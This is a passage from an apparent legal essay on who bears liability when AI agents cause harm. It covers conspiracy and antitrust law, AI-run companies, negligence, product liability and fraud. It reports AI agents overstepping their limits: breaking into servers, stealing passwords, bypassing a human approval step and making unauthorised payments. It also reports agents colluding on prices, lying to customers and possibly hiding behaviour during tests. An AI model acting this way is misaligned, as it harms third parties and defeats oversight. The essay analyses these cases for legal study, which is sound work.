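The police can often act earlier if two people plan a crime together. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Many American statutes also require one of the parties to take a step towards the crime, but that step can be innocent in itself. If Ruth and a colleague had agreed on the plan on day 1, registering the web address might have been enough to convict them both. The usual justification is that groups are more dangerous than individuals because their members divide up the work, encourage one another and find it hard to back out.

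That fairly describes the AI agents in the July 2026 intrusion, but a conspiracy requires an agreement between persons. Under the bilateral rule, which the US federal courts follow, at least two people must genuinely intend the crime. If Ruth's colleague is an undercover police officer only pretending to agree, there is no conspiracy. Under the unilateral rule, which the *Model Penal Code* adopts, Ruth is guilty because she agreed, whatever the officer intended.

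If Ruth makes her agreement with an AI agent, there is clearly no conspiracy under the bilateral rule. Under the unilateral rule only Ruth's state of mind matters, but the Code still requires her to agree with "another person", and an AI agent is not one. This could matter quite often. Ruth might email someone she takes for a corrupt accountant, propose a fraud and receive an enthusiastic yes from a program. Her conduct would be as blameworthy as if a human had replied. A prosecutor might charge her with attempted conspiracy, because attempt law judges people on the facts as they believed them to be, but not every state recognises that offence.

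When AI agents agree only with each other, there is no one like Ruth to charge. If they all work for one company, a court would also have trouble finding two parties. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under the Sherman Act, the main federal competition statute, because they have a single economic interest. Outside competition law, federal prosecutors can charge two employees of the same company with conspiring together, but only because the employees are separate people. In the English case of *R v McDonnell* (1966), the judge held that a man who ran a company alone could not conspire with it, since only one mind was involved. When a company's AI agents coordinate only among themselves, not even one human mind is involved. A thousand agents that plan a break-in together probably form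 no conspiracy, even though they have the features that make conspiracies dangerous.

The answer could be different if the agents work for different companies, because then at least two legal persons might have agreed on something. Competition lawyers already deal with this possibility.

### Agreement between competitors

Two petrol stations on the same road may charge the same high price for years without breaking the law. Each owner can see the other's sign and may realise that cutting the price would only start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. If the owners meet and agree on that price, customers pay the same, but the owners have committed a crime under the Sherman Act, which prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade.

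Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI agents would keep prices high without being told to. They created a market with two sellers, each using an agent built on GPT-4, and ran it for 300 rounds at a time. The agents could see both sellers' past prices but could not send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate. After each round, each agent wrote down its plans for the next.

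Each unit cost $1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, while a monopolist who owned both sellers would have charged about $1.92. The demand formula used in the experiment shows why a seller might be reluctant to cut its price:

| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 22.3 each |
| Both charge $1.92 | 33.8 each |
| One charges $1.65, the other $1.92 | 41.0 and 19.7 |

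A seller who cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.65 gains about 7 in the first round. If its rival retaliates and both end up at $1.47, the first seller loses more than 11 in every later round. Two sellers who understand this can keep prices high without communicating.

The agents charged more than the competitive price, and how much more depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. The average price was about $1.69 when Fish and colleagues reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher when they only repeated that profit was important, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, they repeated this second version with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Models had become much more capable in two years, but the agents still overcharged, at an average price of $1.79.

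Fish and colleagues also tested whether an agent's written plan affects the prices it sets. They returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of about four cents. When they inserted sentences about undercutting the rival, prices fell by about the same amount. The plans therefore influenced the agents' prices, though the effect was only about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A court could reasonably treat such a plan as relevant evidence, but not as a reliable prediction of what the agent will do.

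Other experiments suggest that collusion of this kind is common but easy to disrupt. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several products divided the market between them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model. Two agents, both instructed to value future profits, charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices. It rose to 36% with three sellers but was only 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

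In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the way a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. In a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer, agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price each round kept prices high when they faced each other. Agents that received summaries and revised their strategy only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but their result could help a prosecutor. If a company tried several setups and chose the one that kept its rival's prices high, that choice was a human decision that a court can examine.

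All these agents communicated only through prices, if at all, but the AI safety company Andon Labs let its agents send emails. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and wrote to one another under pseudonyms. The drinks cost $1.50 a bottle, and in TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

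If human managers had sent those emails, they would have committed a crime as soon as they agreed, and the double-crossing would be no defence. A customer who sued the AI agents' owners would have a decent argument, because courts already hold companies to contracts that their programs make. It would be odd if a program could agree to buy drinks on its owner's behalf but not to fix their price. A prosecutor, though, would have to show that a human intended the agreement.

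### Pricing software in the courts

Most real cases so far concern software that several competitors share. Lawyers picture this as a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. The rim is an agreement among the customers, and it is usually the hard part to prove. If there is a rim, courts can apply the "per se" rule and find the arrangement illegal without studying its effects on the market. American prosecutors bring criminal charges only for conduct that falls under this rule.

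In December 2024, a federal court in Seattle let tenants pursue a per se antitrust claim against landlords who used pricing software from Yardi. Two other courts dismissed similar claims about hotel prices, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that in March 2025 the US Justice Department argued, in a health insurance case, that the per se rule can apply even if competitors use a shared algorithm in different ways.

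That November, the department settled its civil case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may now use only rental data that is at least twelve months old, and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement restricts the sharing of private information, but landlords may still use pricing software.

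In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, imagined two competitors who give the same AI model their confidential data and follow its advice on prices. He thought a court might find an agreement if each understood that its data would shape the advice the other received. He said that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system".

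This is persuasive when companies knowingly pool their data. It doesn't help much with the sellers in the original experiment, who shared no private data and never communicated. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude with other sellers, is firmly told no, and lets it set prices. If a competitor does the same, customers may pay near-monopoly prices even though both merchants acted in good faith. Glad himself accepts that the Sherman Act requires a meeting of minds, which these merchants never had.

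Prosecutors have little experience with crimes involving pricing algorithms. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that no court has tested how criminal law applies to them. The best-known criminal case, against a man who sold posters online, ended in a guilty plea in 2015. He had agreed on prices with other sellers before writing software to keep to the agreement, so it was an ordinary conspiracy between people.

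A California law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement and makes claims over such agreements easier to bring. New York has gone further for housing by treating landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow certain rent-setting software as having agreed not to compete. EU law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, which makes it somewhat broader than the Sherman Act. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's highest court held that travel agencies could be liable if they knew of a message on their shared booking system announcing a cap on discounts and did not object. A company in the EU may still watch its rivals' prices and respond to them independently.

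Requiring an agreement made sense when people usually had to talk to keep prices high for long, since the requirement caught most cartels without punishing shopkeepers for checking their rivals' prices. If AI agents can reliably do this without communicating, the requirement will exclude many of the cases that hurt customers most. Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should focus on prices, because high prices harm consumers regardless of the reasoning behind them. But a high price can also come from scarcity or a better product, and a judge would need something besides the price to tell these causes from coordination.

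### The plan the user approved

In all these doctrines, it matters whether a human adopted the machine's plan. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) makes this the central question for compensation claims. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that a plan is more than a prediction of what you will do, because it commits you to a course of action and rules out others. If you plan to catch the eight o'clock train, you can't also plan to be at a concert across town. Plans also have layers, so someone who decides to go to Paris still has to settle how to travel.

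Bratman thought that when two people act together, each intends that they do so, and their smaller plans are compatible. They respond to each other and stay committed to the task, and both know all this. Yao does not believe that current AI systems can share a plan in this sense, but they imitate it well enough for users to trust them. Harm is likely when a user thinks the system shares their plan but it is following a different one.

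One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent pursued that goal by a method he had not approved, agreeing to a sponsorship that cost 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not afford the sponsorship, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

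Yao would have a court use the system's records to answer four questions about the step that caused the harm. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the system's permissions? Was it a high-risk step, such as a large payment, that no one confirmed?

In the bus company example, Ruth set the goal of winning the contract, and the agent stole the rival's bid to achieve it. Nobody had permitted the agent to steal passwords or confirmed that step. On Yao's approach, the agent chose an unauthorised method but kept to its assigned goal. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work and whose mistakes are usually not the client's responsibility. Ruth's company might therefore escape liability as a user, while the company that supplied the agent without adequate limits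 might be liable. If Ruth's company had set up the agent itself, or knowingly given it a free hand, it could share liability.

Yao says the system has drifted if no chain connects the harm to the user's goal. Yao's example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm although the user never asked for anything like that. Yao compares this to an employee's frolic and would make the developer strictly liable for a defective product.

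Comparing the two plans gives a court something definite to look for, but it works less well when the approved plan contains almost no detail. People use AI agents precisely to avoid deciding every step, and "win the contract" leaves all forty steps open. The contractor analogy could also reward users for paying less attention, since a company that never looks at its agent's methods has not controlled them. The frolic analogy is incomplete too, because the victim of a human employee's frolic can still sue the employee. With an AI system there is no employee to sue, so Yao has to bring in the developer by a separate rule. That rule may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the law on frolics.

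### Goals that outlive their authors

Every plan so far had a living person behind it who could, in principle, change it. An AI system might pursue a goal long after the person who set it has died or lost interest. To do that on any scale, it would need to hold property and make contracts, which companies can do in their own name but AI systems can't.

Gervais and Nay state that AI systems can already lawfully operate limited liability companies (LLCs) in several US states without continuous human oversight. The law professor Shawn Bayern described how in 2014. An LLC is a flexible kind of company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. In Bayern's scheme, a founder creates an LLC and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. The founder, who is the only member, then resigns. The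 company still exists and can own property, but no human owns or runs it. The AI system therefore controls a legal person without being one itself.

The most obvious objection is that LLC statutes were written for companies with members. Under a model statute that many states have used, an LLC must dissolve after ninety consecutive days without any. Bayern replied that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. A founder could also try to avoid the problem by setting up two LLCs, each the sole member of the other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would reject this reading, because legislators never meant to let software run companies with no humans behind them. Scherer is probably right about how most judges would react, at least if the company had hurt someone. But a judge has to learn of the company first, and states do not normally check whether an LLC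 still has members.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that such companies would be attractive for crime because they have no human managers to imprison. States also compete for registration fees, so each has little reason to tighten its rules alone. There are practical obstacles, though, because banks have to find out who controls a company before opening an account for it, and somebody has to sign the forms.

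A founder does not need Bayern's scheme if a few compliant humans will stay on as members, own the company on paper and approve whatever the AI system proposes. This arrangement would be lawful almost everywhere, and in practice it might differ very little from a company with no members.

Courts have worried for centuries about people who try to control property after they die. Suppose a woman puts her farmland in a trust, to be passed down through her family under conditions she has chosen. The traditional rule against perpetuities invalidates any interest that might take effect more than 21 years after the death of the last relevant person who was alive when she created it. English law now generally allows 125 years. Several American states have largely abandoned the limit for trusts. South Dakota did so in 1983, and Florida allows a thousand years.

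Those "lives in being" must be human lives, so the founder couldn't extend the period by naming a long-lived AI system. She also couldn't easily leave the land in trust for the AI system's own purposes. English courts generally refuse to enforce a private trust that has no human beneficiaries, and many American states enforce one for only 21 years. Charitable trusts can last forever, but a public official can supervise them and a court can change their purposes if they become impossible or wasteful.

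None of these limits would apply if she put the land into a company, because companies can last indefinitely and the perpetuities rule does not restrict what they own. Legislators could safely allow this because a founder's wishes seldom control a company for long. Shareholders die or sell, new directors have different ideas, and the owners can vote to close the business.

An AI-run company might not change in this way. If the founder told an AGI to buy all the land along a river and never let anyone build on it, the AGI could still be doing so two hundred years later. It could adapt to new laws and markets far better than a written trust could, so her instructions would not become unworkable with age. The company would have no members who could vote for a different purpose. A court could dissolve it if it broke the law, but buying land and refusing to sell it is legal.

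## Who caused the harm

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over the July 2026 intrusion without proving that anybody meant to break in. When nobody intended the harm, a claimant usually alleges negligence (the defendant was careless) or product liability (the defendant supplied something defective). The claimant must also show that the carelessness or defect caused the loss, and a developer's obvious reply is that the AI system caused it.

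*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through such a claim using the assistant that hacked a server to book a midnight class. The user, Alice, gets the assistant from Company Y. The assistant needs personal details from a document she keeps with a cloud provider, Z. The hack causes Z extra downtime and costs it money. Some of the people whose documents it exposes have their identities stolen. Alice had told the assistant, as she did with every new task, to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. Company Y warns in its terms of use that the agent may take unexpected actions, and makes users responsible for them.

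### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Z must show that Company Y owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

The duty is already in doubt, because Y may never have heard of Z. IMDA's working group of lawyers thought that harm to a company like Z was foreseeable, but that the relationship might not be close enough, since a duty to Z would be almost a duty to the whole world. Being a stranger cannot be the whole problem, because drivers owe a duty to every stranger on the road. Z's loss was also purely financial, unlike the injuries and property damage that drivers mostly cause, and English and American courts are reluctant to make careless people pay for a stranger's purely financial losses. Singapore's courts apply the same test to every kind of loss, which may help Z.

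If there is a duty, the court asks what a reasonable company would have done. Y could have tested whether its assistant followed instructions like Alice's, and built in a pause for human approval. The developer of the underlying model could have trained it to refuse illegal acts, and warned Y about any remaining weaknesses. The supplier of the browser tool probably did nothing wrong, since the tool clicked where the model's commands specified. Alice seems to have done at least as much as a "reasonable non-technical user" would. She could have stayed up to watch the assistant, but that would have defeated the purpose of using it.

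American judges sometimes decide how much safety is enough by doing a sum. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that its owner was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose an AI agent performs 10 million tasks a year and causes one serious event per 200,000 tasks, at an average loss of $100,000:

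- Expected events: 10,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 50 a year
- Expected loss: 50 × $100,000 = $5 million a year
- Cost of an effective precaution: $2 million a year

A developer that leaves out the precaution is negligent, even though it can't predict which task will go wrong or whose server will be harmed. A precaution that stopped only half of the events would still be worth buying, because it would save $2.5 million.

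The expected loss is 50 cents per task, and the precaution costs 20 cents per task. Watching each task for five minutes would almost certainly take more than 50 cents' worth of Alice's time. A small firm that ran 100,000 tasks a year would expect to cause $50,000 of harm, so it could not sensibly spend $2 million on prevention. Comparing costs with expected losses therefore tends to put the duty on whoever can fix the system for everybody at once.

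The cost of precautions limits a developer's duty of care. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that each further improvement in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last, so the law cannot sensibly demand perfection. If a system causes 50 harmful events a year, at $100,000 each, and a precaution prevents 80% of them, ten remain, with a total loss of $1 million. If preventing those ten would cost more than $1 million, a developer who takes the first precaution has taken reasonable care, and ten victims a year go uncompensated.

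All this depends on knowing the rate of serious events. Nobody has watched a new agent perform 10 million tasks before its release, and a developer that doesn't look for serious events will find few of them. A court would have to ask what reasonable testing would have revealed. Anthropic found its rate of about one attack per 23,500 test runs by searching records it already had.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

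A careless defendant is liable only for harm its carelessness caused, and courts usually test this by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. If Alice had worded her instruction more strictly, the assistant would probably still have ignored it, so her wording made no difference. But the hack would probably not have happened if Y had made it technically impossible for the assistant to act on an unfamiliar system without approval.

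Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, object that harm usually comes from a combination of problems, such as poor data, excessive permissions and vague instructions, rather than a single defective part. But the law allows an event to have several causes. If the hack required both a model that would try to break in and permissions that let it try, the model's developer and Company Y both caused it. If either fault would have been enough alone, each company could argue that the hack would have happened without its own fault, but courts generally don't let two wrongdoers avoid liability by blaming each other.

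Causation is also hard to prove when the evidence is statistical. Suppose the $2 million precaution would have prevented 45% of the fifty events. It would have saved $2.25 million, so the developer was negligent to leave it out. But each victim must prove that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented their own loss. The chance of that is only 45%, so the developer owes the victims nothing, even though it was negligent towards all fifty.

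Herbosch compares the problem of proving causation in AI cases to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have saved a particular patient. Many American states compensate such patients for the lost chance of a better outcome. Under that approach, each of the fifty victims would receive $45,000. English courts have refused to do this for patients, and American courts have mostly kept it to medicine, so a judge would have to extend the rule to AI.

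### What the developer had to foresee

To be liable, a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that happened, but need not have been able to foresee how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

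IMDA's group applied this rule to a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might not foresee theft, but it would foresee that a trading agent could lose people money, and some members thought that was enough. Herbosch makes a similar argument about AI in general. A hospital can predict that a diagnostic system will misdiagnose some patients, even though it can't predict which scans the system will misread.

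Whether the harm was foreseeable depends a lot on how broadly the court describes it. If the harm in Alice's case is "financial loss", a company that gives an assistant access to credit cards can easily foresee it. If it is "loss from a cyberattack", Y will argue that nobody expects one from an assistant that books classes. The trading example makes the rule look more generous than it is, because the company could foresee losses to its own customers, while the theft harmed other people.

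Herbosch also assumes that the AI performs specific tasks, and accepts that with a more general system, even the kind of harm might be unpredictable. The AI agents of 2026 are already much more general than a program that reads scans. But a company that sells an agent able to use any website can still foresee that something might go wrong on a website.

### The system's own choice

A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability because of an intervening cause, a later act or event that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Another person's deliberate wrongdoing is usually the most likely to break that link. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key in it. A thief drove it away and killed a cyclist, and the English Court of Appeal held that the bus company did not have to compensate her husband.

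Company Y would like to compare its assistant to the thief. The assistant knew it was supposed to ask Alice, considered asking her, and decided to hack Z instead. In a human, that would be a free and deliberate choice.

*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is a better comparison. Seven young offenders escaped from an island camp, allegedly while the officers in charge were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The boys chose to do it, but the officers' job was to stop them, and the House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. A deliberate act rarely breaks the chain of causation if the defendant should have guarded against that very act. Y's carelessness, if there was any, was in supplying an assistant that might make such a choice. OpenAI's position in July was even closer to the officers', because it had software for monitoring its agents and did not run it on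 those tests.

The cyclist's husband could at least in theory sue the thief, and the yacht's owner could sue the boys, but if an AI system's choice broke the chain of causation, the victim would have nobody left to sue. Courts do not relieve a dog's owner of responsibility because the dog decided to bite, and it would be strange to treat a commercial product more generously because it can explain its choices.

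The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) settles part of this by stopping defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. But California Civil Code section 1714.46, which the bill created, still lets them present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow, and a good lawyer could make much of the same defence in different words. Y could not argue to a Californian jury that it is not liable because the assistant chose to hack Z, but it could call an expert to testify that no reasonable test would have revealed the danger. Judges will have to separate these two arguments, although both rely on the same facts.

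The statute may matter more when jurors divide the blame. In a comparative fault system, they might find Y 70% responsible and the model's developer 30%. The statute mentions the fault of "any other person or entity", so a defendant might argue that its AI system is an entity and should bear a share. A court should reject that argument because it would revive the defence that the statute abolishes.

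### Defective products

Product liability focuses on what a company sold rather than how the company behaved. American defendants often begin by denying that they sold a product. In a case over a boy's suicide, Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service. Moody's explains in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* that the court let the claims proceed because they concerned design features, such as the lack of an age check, and not the ideas the chatbot expressed.

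Courts have been more protective of information. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, describes two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. They sued the publisher and lost, because the judges feared that liability would discourage people from writing useful books. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom resembles the encyclopedia, but an agent that breaks into a server does much more than give advice.

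If the agent is a product, the claimant must show that it was defective. Some American courts ask whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, a test that even a careful maker's product can fail. Others ask whether the maker could reasonably have adopted a safer design, which again involves Hand's sum. A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings. An item that departs from its intended design has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable however careful it was.

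Herbosch suggests treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. This makes sense if somebody has mistakenly labelled tumours as healthy tissue. The approach wouldn't cover a model that learned to cheat even though its developer carried out the training as planned. That looks like a design defect, and the claimant would have to propose a better design for a system that even its makers only partly understand.

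The European Union has made such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, as IMDA notes, covers AI systems that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The Directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its release. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness, and the Directive eases some problems of evidence.

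A manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anybody to discover the defect, either when it released the product or during any later period when it still controlled the product. The defence depends on what experts could have discovered, whether or not the company had looked. Y could not succeed merely by showing that nobody could have predicted an attack on Z, because the defect is the assistant's tendency to break into computers when something blocks its way. Since the summer of 2026, anyone who follows the industry has known that AI agents can do this. The defence might protect the first company whose system showed an entirely new tendency, unless national law has removed the defence, as the Directive allows.

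Even so, the Directive would not help most of the victims in Alice's case. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Z cannot claim because it is a company. The people whose data leaked lost privacy and money, and the Directive leaves those losses to other laws. If the assistant had wiped a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could have claimed for their loss. Singapore has no comparable law, and IMDA's group advised against enacting one without further study.

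### Moving the loss by contract

The companies and users behind an AI agent have usually agreed in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. Suppose Z wins $100,000, and a court finds Company Y 60% responsible and the model's developer 40%. Y promised in its contract with the developer to cover any claims by outsiders, and Y's terms of use contain a similar promise from Alice.

| | Developer pays | Company Y pays | Alice pays |
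|---|---|---|---|
| The court's division | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| After Y's contract with the developer | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| After Y's terms of use, if a court enforces them | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

Alice would pay for harm that she had tried to prevent and that the court did not blame on her, because she has the least bargaining power. Y needs a model, so the developer can insist on its terms, while Alice can only accept Y's terms or go without an assistant.

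Legislatures set some limits. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, like its English model, allows a business to make a consumer cover the business's liability only if the term is reasonable, and this term probably isn't. A company cannot use a contract to avoid its liability to an injured person under the EU Directive. Disclaimers can also fail. The Malaysian law firm HHQ, in *Managing liability in agentic AI deployment*, reports that Google was liable for inaccurate AI search summaries although it had warned users about their accuracy.

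Contracts can also help both sides when the parties are more equal. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week while its staff check the purchases only once a week. The company can negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within seven days.

None of these terms binds an outsider. The identity theft victims never agreed to Y's terms, so those terms don't limit whom they can sue. But Z stores Alice's document, so it probably has a contract with her. If that contract forbids users to break into Z's systems, Z could try to sue Alice for breach, perhaps without having to prove that she was careless. The tool rule would then count against her, because it treats the assistant's acts as her own.

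### Who should pay

Herbosch argues from incentives that somebody who had no say in the use of an AI agent, such as a patient or a passing cyclist, should be able to claim against both its developer and whoever deployed it. The developer would face something close to strict liability, because it knows most about the system and can do most to improve it. The deployer would be liable only for relying on the system unreasonably, and more would be expected of it the more it knew. Alice would owe little or nothing, because she knew only that her agent might do something unexpected, which is too vague to be of much use.

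Herbosch points out that if an AI system prevents accidents or helps researchers find new drugs, much of the benefit goes to people who never pay its developer. Making the developer pay for all the harm the system causes could therefore discourage it from building one that does more good than harm. Herbosch would spread part of the cost across society through insurance or subsidies.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a different approach, based on medieval English law on dogs. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anybody can be held accountable for them. They class a city's advice chatbot as a Pomeranian, whose owner must put right its mistakes. A system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Open-source models that thousands of people copy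 and modify are foxes, which the law mostly tolerates. A dangerous system that nobody controls is a wolf, which regulators should keep away from anything important. Weinstock also proposes giving such systems digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and permissions.

Real AI systems can be hard to match to the animals in the analogy. The magazine presents the July intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario, but investigators eventually identified the agents' owner, so the agents were more like escaped pit bulls. Alice's system looked like a Pomeranian when she bought it. The traditional rule that made owners strictly liable for dogs they knew to be dangerous may be more useful here, because copies of an AI model share the same dispositions. If one copy caused serious harm, that could put the developer on notice about a million others.

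Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, looks for the human choices behind the harm. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* reports on Hilbert's 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which separates these choices into five layers:

- **Objective:** what the developer rewards the system for achieving
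- **Training:** the data, design and feedback that shape its behaviour
- **Deployment:** its audience, permissions and safeguards
- **Use:** the instructions that a user gives it
- **Ongoing care:** how companies monitor it and respond to problems

At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. In Alice's case, the court might find that the developer had rewarded the model for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, that Y had given it broad access, and that Alice had asked only for a place in a class. Hilbert doesn't claim that this produces exact percentages. For harm that cannot be divided, Hilbert points to American toxic-waste law, under which one polluter may have to pay for an entire clean-up.

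Hilbert's layers would help a judge divide the damages between companies, but a victim shouldn't have to wait years for the result. IMDA's group considered making one company pay first and then recover shares from the others, which would fit well with Herbosch's reasoning. Its members, who included employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI, disagreed about strict liability. Some objected that it would treat companies that tested their agents thoroughly the same as those that did not. The Business Times goes further and suggests that the incentive to test would disappear.

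The earlier figures show that strict liability still gives a developer a financial reason to be careful. A developer that skips the precaution pays $5 million a year in compensation. Spending $2 million on the precaution prevents 80% of the events and cuts compensation to $1 million, which saves the developer $2 million overall. The objection that strict liability encourages carelessness has more force for users, who might take less care if somebody else always paid, but a court can reduce a careless user's compensation.

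A better objection is that the possible harm has no clear limit. Strict liability has usually applied to dangers with a fairly clear scope, such as explosives or tigers. An agent with internet access could harm almost anyone, and insurers dislike open-ended risks. IMDA's group discussed capping liability or limiting it to high-risk uses. A cap would make insurance easier to buy, but victims of the largest disasters would recover the smallest share of their losses.

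### Systems that work around their safeguards

IMDA's paper mentions a real AI agent that fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering had to approve the release of the fix, but was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

Such behaviour seems at first to make no difference to foreseeability, since the route around a safeguard is only the manner in which the harm happens, like the explosion in the manhole. Every published incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. Some members of IMDA's group argued that because everyone knows AI agents are unpredictable, anyone who develops or uses one has accepted the risk. That goes too far. If foreseeing "something unexpected" were enough, foreseeability would exclude nothing and negligence would become strict liability.

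The cost-benefit calculation also has a strange result, because the case for requiring a safeguard weakens as the system gets better at evading it. For example, the $2 million precaution might prevent 80% of serious events at first, but only 30% once the system has become better at evading it. The precaution would then save $1.5 million, which is less than it costs.

A court can avoid this result by considering other precautions, such as removing some of the agent's permissions or not offering the service. If the agent gave users only 30 cents of benefit per task, the total would be $3 million a year against $5 million of expected harm, and a careful company would not run it. But the rate of serious events would have to be measured again whenever the system changed, because earlier tests would be weak evidence about an agent that had since learned to pass them.

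An AGI would make it harder to say what kind of harm is foreseeable. If it spent a year running a business, it could cause almost any kind of loss to almost anyone. Looking at the powers people gave it could narrow the question. A company that lets a system make payments should foresee financial loss, and one that lets it run code should foresee damage to computers. This approach works only while the system stays within those powers. The July agents collected other people's passwords and used them to gain access that nobody had given the agents. A developer that could foresee this would also be responsible for what its system did with the new access.

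## What follows when the system conceals

An AI system can deceive strangers for its operator's benefit, deceive the operator, or deceive its developer. If a sales agent lies to a customer, the customer will want compensation from an operator that never knew about the lie. If an accounting agent hides a loss from the firm that runs it, a court may treat the firm as having known about the loss all along. A model might also disguise its behaviour during its developer's tests. Developers have to tell some regulators about deceptive models, but they can report only the deception they notice.

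### Lies to customers

Suppose Priya wants to buy a used campervan from a dealer whose AI agent answers questions and closes sales. She asks whether the van has ever leaked. The previous owner had emailed the dealer a repair bill for a rotten floor. The agent has processed the bill, but no human has read it. The agent replies that the van has always been dry, and Priya pays $40,000. The van would be worth $45,000 if that were true, but it is worth $25,000.

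To prove fraud, Priya must show that the dealer made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true (scienter), and meant her to rely on it. She must also show that she reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The statement counts as the dealer's, just as the chatbot's advice counted as Air Canada's. But nobody at the dealership knew about the leak, or even that Priya had asked, so she can't prove scienter or that the dealer meant her to rely on the answer.

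She would have a much better case if a human salesman had told the same lie. In *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, DeMott (2003) gives the example of Isabella, an art collector who sells a painting through her legal agent, Bernard. He tells the buyer it is a Vermeer, although he knows it is a forgery. Isabella believes it is genuine, but the law treats her as knowing what Bernard knew, so the buyer can sue her for fraud too.

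Holding a principal responsible for an agent's concealment can be harsh. In *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), a couple had renovated and sold a house in San Francisco, and owed the buyer more than $200,000 for defects they had not disclosed. A court found that the wife had not known about her husband's deception. But he was also her business partner, and the US Supreme Court held that she could not escape the debt by going bankrupt.

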